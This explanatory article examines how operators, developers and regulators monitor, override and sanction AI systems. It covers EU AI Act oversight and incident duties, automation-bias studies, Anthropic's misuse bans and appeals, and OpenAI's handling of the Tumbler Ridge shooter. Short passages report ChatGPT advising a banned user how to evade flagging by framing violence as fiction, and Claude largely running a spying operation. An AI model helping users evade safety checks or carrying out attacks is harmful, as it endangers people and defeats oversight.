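# How AI systems are monitored, sanctioned and overridden by operators, developers and regulators

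## What enforcement against an AI system consists of

More than one party can stop or correct most AI systems in commercial use. The operator is the business or public body that uses the system in its own product or work. The developer is the company that trains or builds it, and that often supplies the same model to a great many operators. The regulator is a public authority with legal power to investigate, restrict or penalise either of them. (In the European Union's AI Act the operator is the "deployer" and the developer the "provider".)

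Enforcement by operators, developers and regulators has three functions. Detection means finding out that a system, or someone using it, has broken a rule or caused harm. An override stops, reverses or limits what the system is doing, whether or not anyone is at fault. A sanction is a penalty for a breach, such as a ban, a fine or the loss of a permit.

A hypothetical case shows which party performs each function. A pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot runs on a language model that the chain rents from a developer. After the developer updates the model, the chatbot tells some customers that they can safely take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a combination that can cause internal bleeding.

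A pharmacist on the chain's help desk may notice the problem first, by reading a transcript. The developer's staff probably never see that transcript, but they may notice that complaints from several medical customers have gone up since Monday. The regulator tends to hear last, from a hospital doctor, a newspaper, or the chain itself if the event is a serious incident, one harmful enough that a law or code requires a report within a set time.

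The overrides differ in reach. The pharmacist can phone the customer and correct the answer. The chain can switch the chatbot off. The developer can restore last week's model, which fixes the fault for every operator at once, including those who had not noticed it. While it is still investigating, the regulator can order the chain to take the service down temporarily to prevent serious harm. This kind of order is called an interim measure.

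Any sanctions come later. The chain may make the developer pay under their contract. The developer may close the chain's account if its terms forbade medical advice without a pharmacist's review. The regulator may fine either company. Cutting off the chain's access is an override if the developer does it on Tuesday because people may bleed, but a sanction if the developer does it in June because the chain broke the contract. The two cases differ in what the developer should know before acting and what the chain must do to regain access.

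### Three kinds of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) classifies human oversight by what the overseer watches and can change. In real-time oversight, someone follows the outputs as they appear and halts, alters or overrides a single one before it does harm. In the paper's example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight examines many cases together, often over days or weeks, and leads to retraining or redesigning the system or changing the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to insist that a model be retrained.

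These correspond only roughly to operator, developer and regulator. Gaube and colleagues describe roles, and one person can hold several of them. Their compliance officer works for the hospital, which is the operator. In the pharmacy case, the help desk oversees the system in real time and the developer's engineers do systemic work, but the chain's own lawyers may be doing compliance work well before any authority gets in touch.

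Every kind of oversight repeats the same four steps of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. An intervention can also pass a problem on to people with other powers. In the radiology example, the radiologist corrects the individual report, and the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.

Human oversight can fail in many ways. The right signals have to reach the overseer, who must notice them, interpret them correctly, and have the authority, skill and practical means to act. People are bad at long stretches of passive watching, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting whatever the machine produces. An overseer with responsibility but no real control may become a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical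 diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. Identifying that risk on paper is useful, but it doesn't establish that oversight designed this way prevents harm.

The interventions listed (correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, retraining or redesigning the system) are all overrides or steps towards one, and none imposes a penalty. Older work on law enforcement covers sanctions.

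### When a fine deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He wrote the expected utility as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence and f the punishment expressed in money. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this shrinks to a comparison: the breach pays if the gain is larger than p·f.

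Suppose the law requires a pharmacist to review the chatbot's medical answers. Skipping the review would save the chain €20m, and the fine for skipping it is €100m. If the chance of being caught and fined is 10%, the expected fine is €10m, which is less than the chain would save. Skipping the review stops being profitable when that chance reaches 20%, because the expected fine then equals the saving.

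Becker's formula has no term for delay, but economists usually account for delay by discounting. If the fine arrives five years after the saving, then at a discount rate of 10% a year the expected €25m is worth 25/1.1⁵, or about €15.5m, today. That is less than the €20m saving, so the same fine at the same odds no longer deters. In this example, any delay beyond about two years and four months removes the deterrent.

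Raising p, the chance of punishment, takes inspectors and courts, while raising f, the fine, costs the state very little. Becker showed that if offenders are neutral towards risk, the cheapest policy is to set f very high and p close to zero. But *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) points out that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, and Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. For an offender who prefers risk, halving p and doubling f makes the breach more attractive, even though p·f stays the same. Becker interpreted American data on major felonies as showing that offenders prefer risk, but companies may not.

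The worked example therefore assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, knows p and f, can pay the fine, and decides as a single agent. Most importantly, it assumes that the firm chooses to commit the breach. If nobody at the pharmacy chain understood that an update could change the medical answers, nobody made a calculation that the fine could have changed.

### When to step in without proof of fault

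On the Tuesday, nobody knows who is to blame, and it may not even be clear that the chatbot is dangerous. Someone still has to decide whether to switch it off. Let p now be the probability that harm will follow if no one acts, H the harm that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting needlessly. Intervention is worthwhile when

p·H > (1 − p)·C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold, p*. If H = 90 and C = 10, in whatever unit, p* is 10%, so the chain should switch the chatbot off even though it is probably harmless. A narrower order, which blocks only questions about combining drugs and leaves the rest of the service running, might reduce C to 1. If that order prevents just as much harm, the threshold drops to 1/91, or about 1%. If it prevents half as much, the threshold is about 2%, which is still very low.

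A medical model of the same form calculates how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, though it has not been widely adopted in clinical practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which requires that the probability and the value of the outcomes be independent of each other and that no further test be available. The second condition often fails for software, since an engineer can usually run more tests the same day. The choice is then between acting now and testing first, and the formula leaves out the value of the information that a short wait would bring. It also requires H and C to be on a common scale, so somebody has to decide how many inconvenienced customers equal one internal bleed.

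The same calculation can be applied to criminal courts. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) sets out a formula from the 1960s by the legal scholar John Kaplan. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 91%. The chatbot's threshold was 10% only because the relative weight of the two possible mistakes was different.

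An override can come before any finding of fault, but a sanction normally cannot. The main reason is that a needless pause loses some business and can end the next morning, while a wrongful fine or lost licence punishes someone who did nothing wrong. An override also requires a judgement about what the system will probably do next, while a sanction requires a finding about what somebody did. Polinsky and Shavell explain that under strict liability the state has to know only the harm the party caused, but under a fault rule it must also find out what the party stood to gain or what the precaution it skipped would have cost. Both inquiries take time, and the fault inquiry takes longer.

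The evidence standard for a measure is how strong the proof must be before someone may take it. The percentages are best treated as a way of thinking about this standard, because they change a great deal with the inputs. Kaplan's formula counts only the two kinds of error and leaves out the value of a correct verdict. Jellema reports that several writers kept the ten-to-one ratio, added plausible values for correct verdicts, and got results from 55% to 95%. The threshold for intervention does not have this problem as long as H and C measure the difference between acting and not acting, which is how Pauker and Kassirer defined their terms. Someone still has to choose values for H and C.

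In some legal systems, a court deciding whether to restrain a person thought dangerous considers both how likely the harm is and how sure it is of that probability. The same question arises for preventive measures against the chatbot, because a 10% risk estimated from three transcripts is much less reliable than one estimated from three thousand.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that can show a breach still has to choose a response. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed that regulators should have a graded set of responses and let firms see it. The base of this "enforcement pyramid" is persuasion, which should resolve most cases. The higher levels are, in order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a shutdown or temporary suspension of the licence, and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up when the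 firm refuses to cooperate, and eases off once the firm cooperates.

A regulator whose only power is drastic is weaker than it looks, because it can rarely justify using that power. If an authority can only take a television station off the air, hardly any offence will be serious enough to warrant it, and the station can work that out. Firms may also benefit from haggling over compliance while the penalty stays the same, but a penalty that rises as they haggle removes that advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite add that persuasion helps with detection, because staff tell friendly inspectors more than they tell inspectors who act like police. The inspectors can use that information if they later have to be tough.

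Part of the case for starting with persuasion is that not everyone calculates as Becker's offender does. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, cites a study by Paternoster and Simpson of business students' intentions to commit corporate crimes. For students who held personal moral codes, the codes predicted compliance better than the threat of sanctions did, although the threat mattered too. The study measured students' stated intentions, so it is modest evidence about how executives behave. The earlier book's survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group that almost never used their enormous powers, but the data could not show how well those agencies achieved their goals, so the book does not prove that the pyramid works.

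For dangerous technology, the most important objection to the enforcement pyramid is that some risks leave no time to escalate step by step. Baldwin and Black argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that where a catastrophe is possible, the right reaction may be to go straight to the upper levels. Braithwaite had answered this objection in 2005. He would keep the presumption of starting at the base even for safety breaches at a nuclear power plant, but a regulator could set it aside for compelling reasons. Where managers are not competent to comply, he thinks the regulator should remove them or take away the licence.

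That leaves the regulator to judge what counts as "compelling reasons". But distinguishing overrides from sanctions resolves much of the disagreement. A regulator can take the pharmacy chatbot offline within the hour and still start with a polite phone call when addressing who is to blame. Ayres and Braithwaite put suspension near the top of the pyramid because they were thinking of it as a punishment. A regulator who uses it to stop harm need not try the lower levels first.

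Other criticisms of the pyramid still apply. Baldwin and Black note that a firm may face several regulators whose signals conflict. They also cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's criticism that the pyramid ties the response to how cooperative the firm is, so a cooperative firm that did great harm may be treated more leniently than an uncooperative one that did little. Agencies may also not escalate at all unless their evidence would support the most severe sanction. English fisheries inspectors, for instance, gave some written warnings only where the same evidence would probably have stood up in court.

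### Reform routes

A reform route is the procedure by which a sanctioned party appeals or regains permission, or by which the rule itself changes. The pharmacy chain can appeal, arguing that the finding against it was wrong, or it can accept the finding, fix the chatbot and ask for its permission back, citing new tests. In Braithwaite's pyramid, the regulator moves back down once the party has repaired the problem.

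Changing a rule is separate from enforcing it. Ayres and Braithwaite describe another pyramid, for whole industries, which runs from self-regulation, through rules that firms write and the state ratifies and enforces, up to direct commands with automatic punishment. A government can move an industry up or down this pyramid depending on how the industry performs. Pressure to change a rule can also start with a single case. The pharmacy chain might admit that it skipped the pharmacist's review but argue that the requirement is foolish for questions about opening hours. If the regulator agrees and narrows the rule, the chain may still owe its fine for the medical answers, while every other pharmacy with a chatbot benefits from the change.

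## Operators: the human power to override a high-risk system

The European Union's AI Act requires operators of high-risk AI systems to have people who can override those systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. An employer that rents software to rank job applicants would therefore have to give someone the power to overrule the ranking. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

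### What the overseer and the operator must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about the developer. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build safeguards in, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or both. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to spot odd behaviour, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and to stop the system in a safe state. (That last part is easier with hiring software than with a moving car.)

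In the hiring example, the recruiter has to know what a score of 62 measures, be free to interview someone the software ranked last, and be able to switch the ranking off and read the applications by hand. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the test is whether the human is capable of oversight, so merely having one present does not meet it. Bauer cites draft Commission guidelines under which a system remains high-risk if the person placed between it and the decision cannot in fact overturn its output.

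For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the developer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which regulates products.

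"Reason to consider" is a low standard of evidence, so the employer does not have to prove that the software discriminates before switching it off. Acting without proof of fault makes sense here because reading applications by hand for a week does little harm compared with wrongly rejecting hundreds of people. Article 26 contains no procedure for resuming use, so the employer would presumably have to agree with the developer and the authority on when the system is safe enough to switch back on.

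### How fast someone must report

A serious incident triggers further deadlines. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The operator must immediately inform the developer first and then the authorities. The developer must file a report within the time limits listed on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

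| Event | Latest report after awareness | Latest measures by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days | 22 days |
| Death | 10 days | 17 days |
| Critical infrastructure disruption, or an infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days | 9 days |

These deadlines are maximums. The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused it. If someone died, it must report as soon as it suspects the system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause, but Article 73 does not require it to wait for their permission. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

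All of these periods start when the developer or operator becomes aware of the incident. If the recruiter never notices that the software is rejecting every applicant over 50, they don't start.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

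The main reason was that technical standards were late. In the adopted text, the Council of the EU says these standards provide technical solutions that developers can use to ensure they comply. The European Commission had also cited missing guidance, the late designation of national authorities and the cost of compliance. It proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are late again, unless legislators move the dates a second time.

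Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended articles, which do not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. They do postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty in Article 73 probably has little to apply to until those rules take effect. A system already on the market when the duties start will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer could go on using a 2026 hiring tool for years without complying with either article.

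### Whether people use the power

The law can give an overseer the power to reject a wrong output, but the overseer still has to notice that it is wrong. Bauer cites a crossover study in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked MRI scans of the knee for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read the same 200 cases twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, in an order assigned at random. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its displayed confidence was low.

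With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The clinicians still made 290 errors across 8,000 readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the clinician had been right without the AI but gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of a small number of errors, not the share of the AI's mistakes that clinicians accepted. The AI corrected clinicians 833 times, about six times as often as it misled them. A better measure of the power to override is how often clinicians kept the right answer when the AI was wrong and they had been right without it. They did so in roughly three quarters of these readings, which made up about 7% of the total. Some of the other cases may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings, since clinicians also switched from a wrong answer to the right one against the AI's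 advice in 0.8% of readings.

The warnings did not prevent the problem. The AI misled clinicians especially often when it displayed a confidence of only 25%. Afterwards the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. This is a problem for a law that relies partly on overseers' awareness of their own bias. The AI misled the average sports medicine expert 1.6 times in 200 cases, compared with 4.5 times for the average clinician from outside the specialty. But this was a laboratory test of a single diagnosis, with no patients to examine and no consequences for errors, and two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

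Research on mammograms has produced much worse results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Such frequent errors after a run of correct suggestions make this a severe test, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

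AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So automation bias can affect overseers before they have any disagreement with the AI to resolve, because they search less thoroughly for something it has already ruled out.

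Explanations may not solve this. Jabbour and co-authors gave clinicians in 13 US states short patient cases with predictions from a biased AI, and pictures explaining the predictions did not significantly help the clinicians resist them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Developers could also withhold the outputs most likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would cut misleading by 41.7%, but total errors by only 8.6%. Their study and the later *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* both simulated this rather than testing it on clinicians, so neither can show how clinicians would react when the AI's usual answer is missing.

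### A pledge to show that oversight works

Clients face the same uncertainty as regulators. A law firm may promise that a lawyer checks every contract its AI drafts, but the client can't tell from a finished contract whether that lawyer would have caught a mistake. Bauer models how the firm could prove that its checks are effective by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails. The model's "penalty ceiling" is the most that courts will make the firm pay under such a promise, not a fine on the overseer.

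A firm whose lawyers really check will seldom have to pay, so it can afford a pledge that a careless firm cannot. If that holds, clients can use the pledge to tell the two apart. Let v be the value of the job and θ the chance that the client can prove a failure that has occurred. To compensate the client fully on average, the pledged payment L must be at least v/θ. L also cannot exceed either the capital the firm can pay from or m·v, where m is the largest multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. If M is the smaller of m and the firm's capital divided by v, the pledge works only when θ is at least 1/M.

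Bauer sets θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ̄). Here θ₀ is the basic chance of proof, ξ is how heavily the producer and the checker rely on the same AI model, and κ̄ is the share of AI errors that such models have in common. A checker who uses the same model as the producer is likely to miss the same mistakes. Substituting this into the condition gives the model's central inequality:

ξκ̄ ≤ 1 − 1/(Mθ₀).

For a job worth €100,000, with θ₀ = 0.85 and ξκ̄ = 0.4, θ is 0.51 and the firm must pledge about €196,000. If the firm has €500,000 and courts will enforce four times the loss, M is 4, the right-hand side is 0.71 and the pledge works. If the firm has only €150,000, M is 1.5, the right-hand side drops to 0.22 and the pledge fails. If courts enforce no more than the actual loss, M is at most 1 and the pledge fails even when producer and checker share no model.

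Bauer's main addition is that m may depend on what people expect it to be. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts have refused to enforce such a sum only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes a court would count working human oversight as a legitimate interest only in cases where a pledge could separate careful firms from careless ones at the multiple people expect. If F(m) is the share of such cases, the next expected multiple is 1 + λF(m), where λ is the most courts will add to the actual loss. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England.

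In Bauer's calibration, the tipping point is an expected multiple of 1.77. If firms expect a multiple of 2, F is about 0.46, so the next expected multiple is 2.38, and it keeps rising to 4. If they expect 1.5, F is only about 0.01, and the multiple falls to 1.03 and then to 1. A long enough loss of insurance cover could therefore reduce the multiple to 1, where the law requires only compensation, and restoring the cover would not by itself bring the higher multiple back.

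The proof-checking program Lean has verified the core logic of this trap, but its relevance depends on assumptions about courts. Bauer knows of no judgment that treats the upkeep of human oversight as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would reduce the multiple to 1 in that country. In the United States, the rules on agreed damages already do not allow it. The feedback would also disappear if courts recognised the interest regardless of whether pledges could separate firms. Firms might avoid the ceiling by writing the pledge as a price adjustment, which the English doctrine does not cover. The value of λ comes from one line of English cases about default interest. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

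### The overseer as the person to blame

Bauer's pledge would make the firm pay when oversight fails, but critics of human oversight worry that the overseer will be blamed instead. A company can have a recruiter sign off on the software's assessments of applicants, set a pace that allows no real review, and point to the recruiter's signature when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues similarly warned about overseers who have responsibility without control. In court, much may depend on how the parties describe the AI. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) summarises a study of potential jurors in a malpractice case, which found that how the AI data was presented affected the outcome.

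Articles 14 and 26 place duties on developers and operators, not on the overseer personally. But Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven split of responsibility for dealing with automation bias, in which the developer's part is to enable awareness of it. The clinicians in the knee study were explicitly warned about the bias, and the AI still misled them. Blaming an individual clinician for an error that the researchers could predict on average would do little to prevent further errors.

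The best reply is that the law can require the conditions for real oversight and somebody can check them. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, although a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the necessary support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises operators to have evidence of how each system is used, monitored, logged and escalated. If the logs also record staff decisions, they can show how long overseers spend on each case and how often overseers depart from the AI's output. In the knee study, average reading time fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4 with the AI. A drop like that may be a real saving or may mean that people have stopped looking, so an inspector would need to know whether readers stayed accurate on the cases the AI got wrong.

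Bauer objects that a regulator can verify capability no better than a client can, because both see only procedure, which is a poor proxy. This is true of training certificates but less true of a test in which the operator slips known errors into a recruiter's normal work and counts how many the recruiter catches, much as the mammogram experiments did. One weakness of such a test is that people who know errors are coming may pay more attention than usual. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists overriding decisions when necessary among the things Article 14 expects of overseers, and planted errors test directly whether they do so. If most recruiters at a company miss the planted errors, the fault probably lies with the workload, the training or the software, which the operator and the developer are responsible for fixing.

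## Developers and their users: account bans and reports to the police

Developers sometimes deal with harm done by their own models, as in the agent break-ins of July 2026, but they act far more often against the people who use those models. They usually close the user's account, and in rare cases they also tell the police. The developer writes the rules, looks for breaches, decides on the ban and hears the appeal, all without needing a court's permission.

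### From detection to a ban at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, investigates misuse. Leads come from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The detection tools include classifiers, programs trained to sort content into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also lists user reports as a source of leads.

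Investigators then work out what the person was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they also identify the person, company or government behind the activity. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public when it considers this relevant.

A developer may ban an account without proof of bad intent. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five cases of work that could support biological weapons development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they meant harm. One user asked for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn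 the research into a weapon, but it says it banned the accounts in every case it reported.

Banning a scientist on suspicion is easy to justify as an override, since an innocent scientist would lose only a writing assistant. But a permanent ban is also a penalty, and nobody has shown that the scientist did anything wrong. Anthropic can also warn or suspend users, so it could suspend an account on suspicion and close it permanently only after finding that the user broke the rules.

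### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared each user's behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. Anthropic banned many more accounts in that period, and the researchers selected the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the sample is not random.

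Most of these users were preparing for attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) used Claude for tasks such as writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of users rated medium risk or higher by Anthropic's own risk score rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second.

Anthropic relies on a risk score because simpler signs of danger no longer work well. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques barely distinguishes them. A state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, similar to the number used by many medium-risk users, but it received the maximum risk score of 100. Claude had carried out most of that operation with little human input.

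The rise from 33% to 56% may well reflect more dangerous attackers, but it could also reflect a change in whom Anthropic catches. Suppose a third of malicious users were higher-risk throughout the year, and Anthropic was at first equally likely to catch and document each of them. If it then became about 2.6 times as likely to catch a higher-risk user as a lower-risk one, the higher-risk share of the sample would rise from 33% to 56% with no change in the users. The selection rule makes the two explanations harder to separate, since an elaborate attack probably leaves more detail to study than a clumsy one.

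The study also can't show how much misuse Anthropic missed, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Those 832 accounts could be nearly all of the abusive accounts or only one in a hundred. Estimating how many were missed would require a second, independently compiled list of malicious accounts. For example, if a security firm traced 100 such accounts from victims' computers and Anthropic had already banned 60 of them, Anthropic's detection rate would be roughly 60%. That estimate would be too high if the accounts that are easy for the firm to find are also easy for Anthropic to find.

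### How long two operations ran

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so their durations can't be treated as averages.

In one case, criminals stole an API key, a code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms. One attacker used the key for roughly three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. The requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer, which probably made them harder to spot. Three weeks is a long time compared with the speed of the attacks, since in another of the group's breaches only hours passed between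 first entry and bulk theft of data. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its owner, who has broken no rule.

In the second case, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counts this as illicit distillation, the covert extraction of a model's capabilities to train a rival. The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026. During one ten-day period, almost 300,000 requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of between five and six requests per account per day, which an ordinary user could easily send. Anyone who examined a single account might have found nothing odd about it, and closing it would not have stopped the others.

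Both figures measure how long the activity lasted. That includes the time before Anthropic noticed it and the time Anthropic spent investigating, so the figures don't show how quickly Anthropic acted once it knew.

A ban can also come too late to stop the misuse. Anthropic believes that a consultant in Bamako, working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used other models running on local computers, so banning the consultant did not affect it.

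### What the appeal figures show

Investigations like these make up a tiny part of Anthropic's enforcement. The company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). The latest figures on its Transparency Hub show 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals combine bans for usage policy breaches, terms of service breaches and use from unsupported countries.

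To appeal, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team can look into the case again. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Its reversal rate was therefore 42,000/398,000, or about 10.6% of appeals, and 42,000/11,400,000, or about 0.4% of bans. (Both are approximate, since some appeals may concern bans from the previous period.)

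The true rate of wrongful bans is probably below 10.6%, but it may be well above 0.4%. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal, and those accounts are unlikely to be typical. A person who lost an account for no good reason has more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts. However, some wrongly banned people will just switch to a competitor. If Anthropic's bans were wrong as often among people who did not appeal as among those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes, rather than 42,000.

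When Anthropic reviews appeals against its own bans, it may uphold a wrong ban or reverse a correct one to give somebody a second chance. An outside reviewer could learn much more by checking a random sample of 1,000 bans, including those that nobody appealed.

The share of appeals that lead Anthropic to reverse a ban has recently tripled. In the second half of 2024, the company reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4.2% (Anthropic, 2025). A year later it reversed 1,700 after 52,000 appeals, or about 3.3%. The rate then rose to 10.6% as the number of bans grew nearly eightfold. One plausible explanation is that banning on this scale caught more innocent users, but more lenient reviewers would produce the same figures.

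### Tumbler Ridge

Closing an account does not protect people the user plans to hurt by other means. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to decide in June 2025 whether one user was planning violence and whether to tell the police.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed a teaching assistant and five students at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities".

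OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. The threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI banned the account and did not report it.

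Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that some employees urged the company to alert the authorities. Police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI did not report the chats, so nobody could consider them together with the guns.

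After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her through the second account on how to avoid being flagged again by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If so, the ban may have made her harder to detect.

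### What OpenAI changed and what governments asked for

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and demanded stronger safeguards, clearer ways to report credible threats and a direct point of contact for Canadian police. Two days later O'Leary agreed to set up the contact. She also promised better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

The most important change was to the referral test. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it can now find one even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the same policy publicly in April. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account under the new test.

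OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts before the shooting, several months before the letter. O'Leary did not say when the more flexible test took effect. If OpenAI was already using it by early February, applying it to old bans might have led the company to report this user in time. The office of Canada's AI minister says OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, but that it is too early to call the company's measures sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices.

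OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. In September the province sued OpenAI in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes its claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". Families and survivors have also sued. These are allegations, and even a prompt call might not have prevented an attack eight months later.

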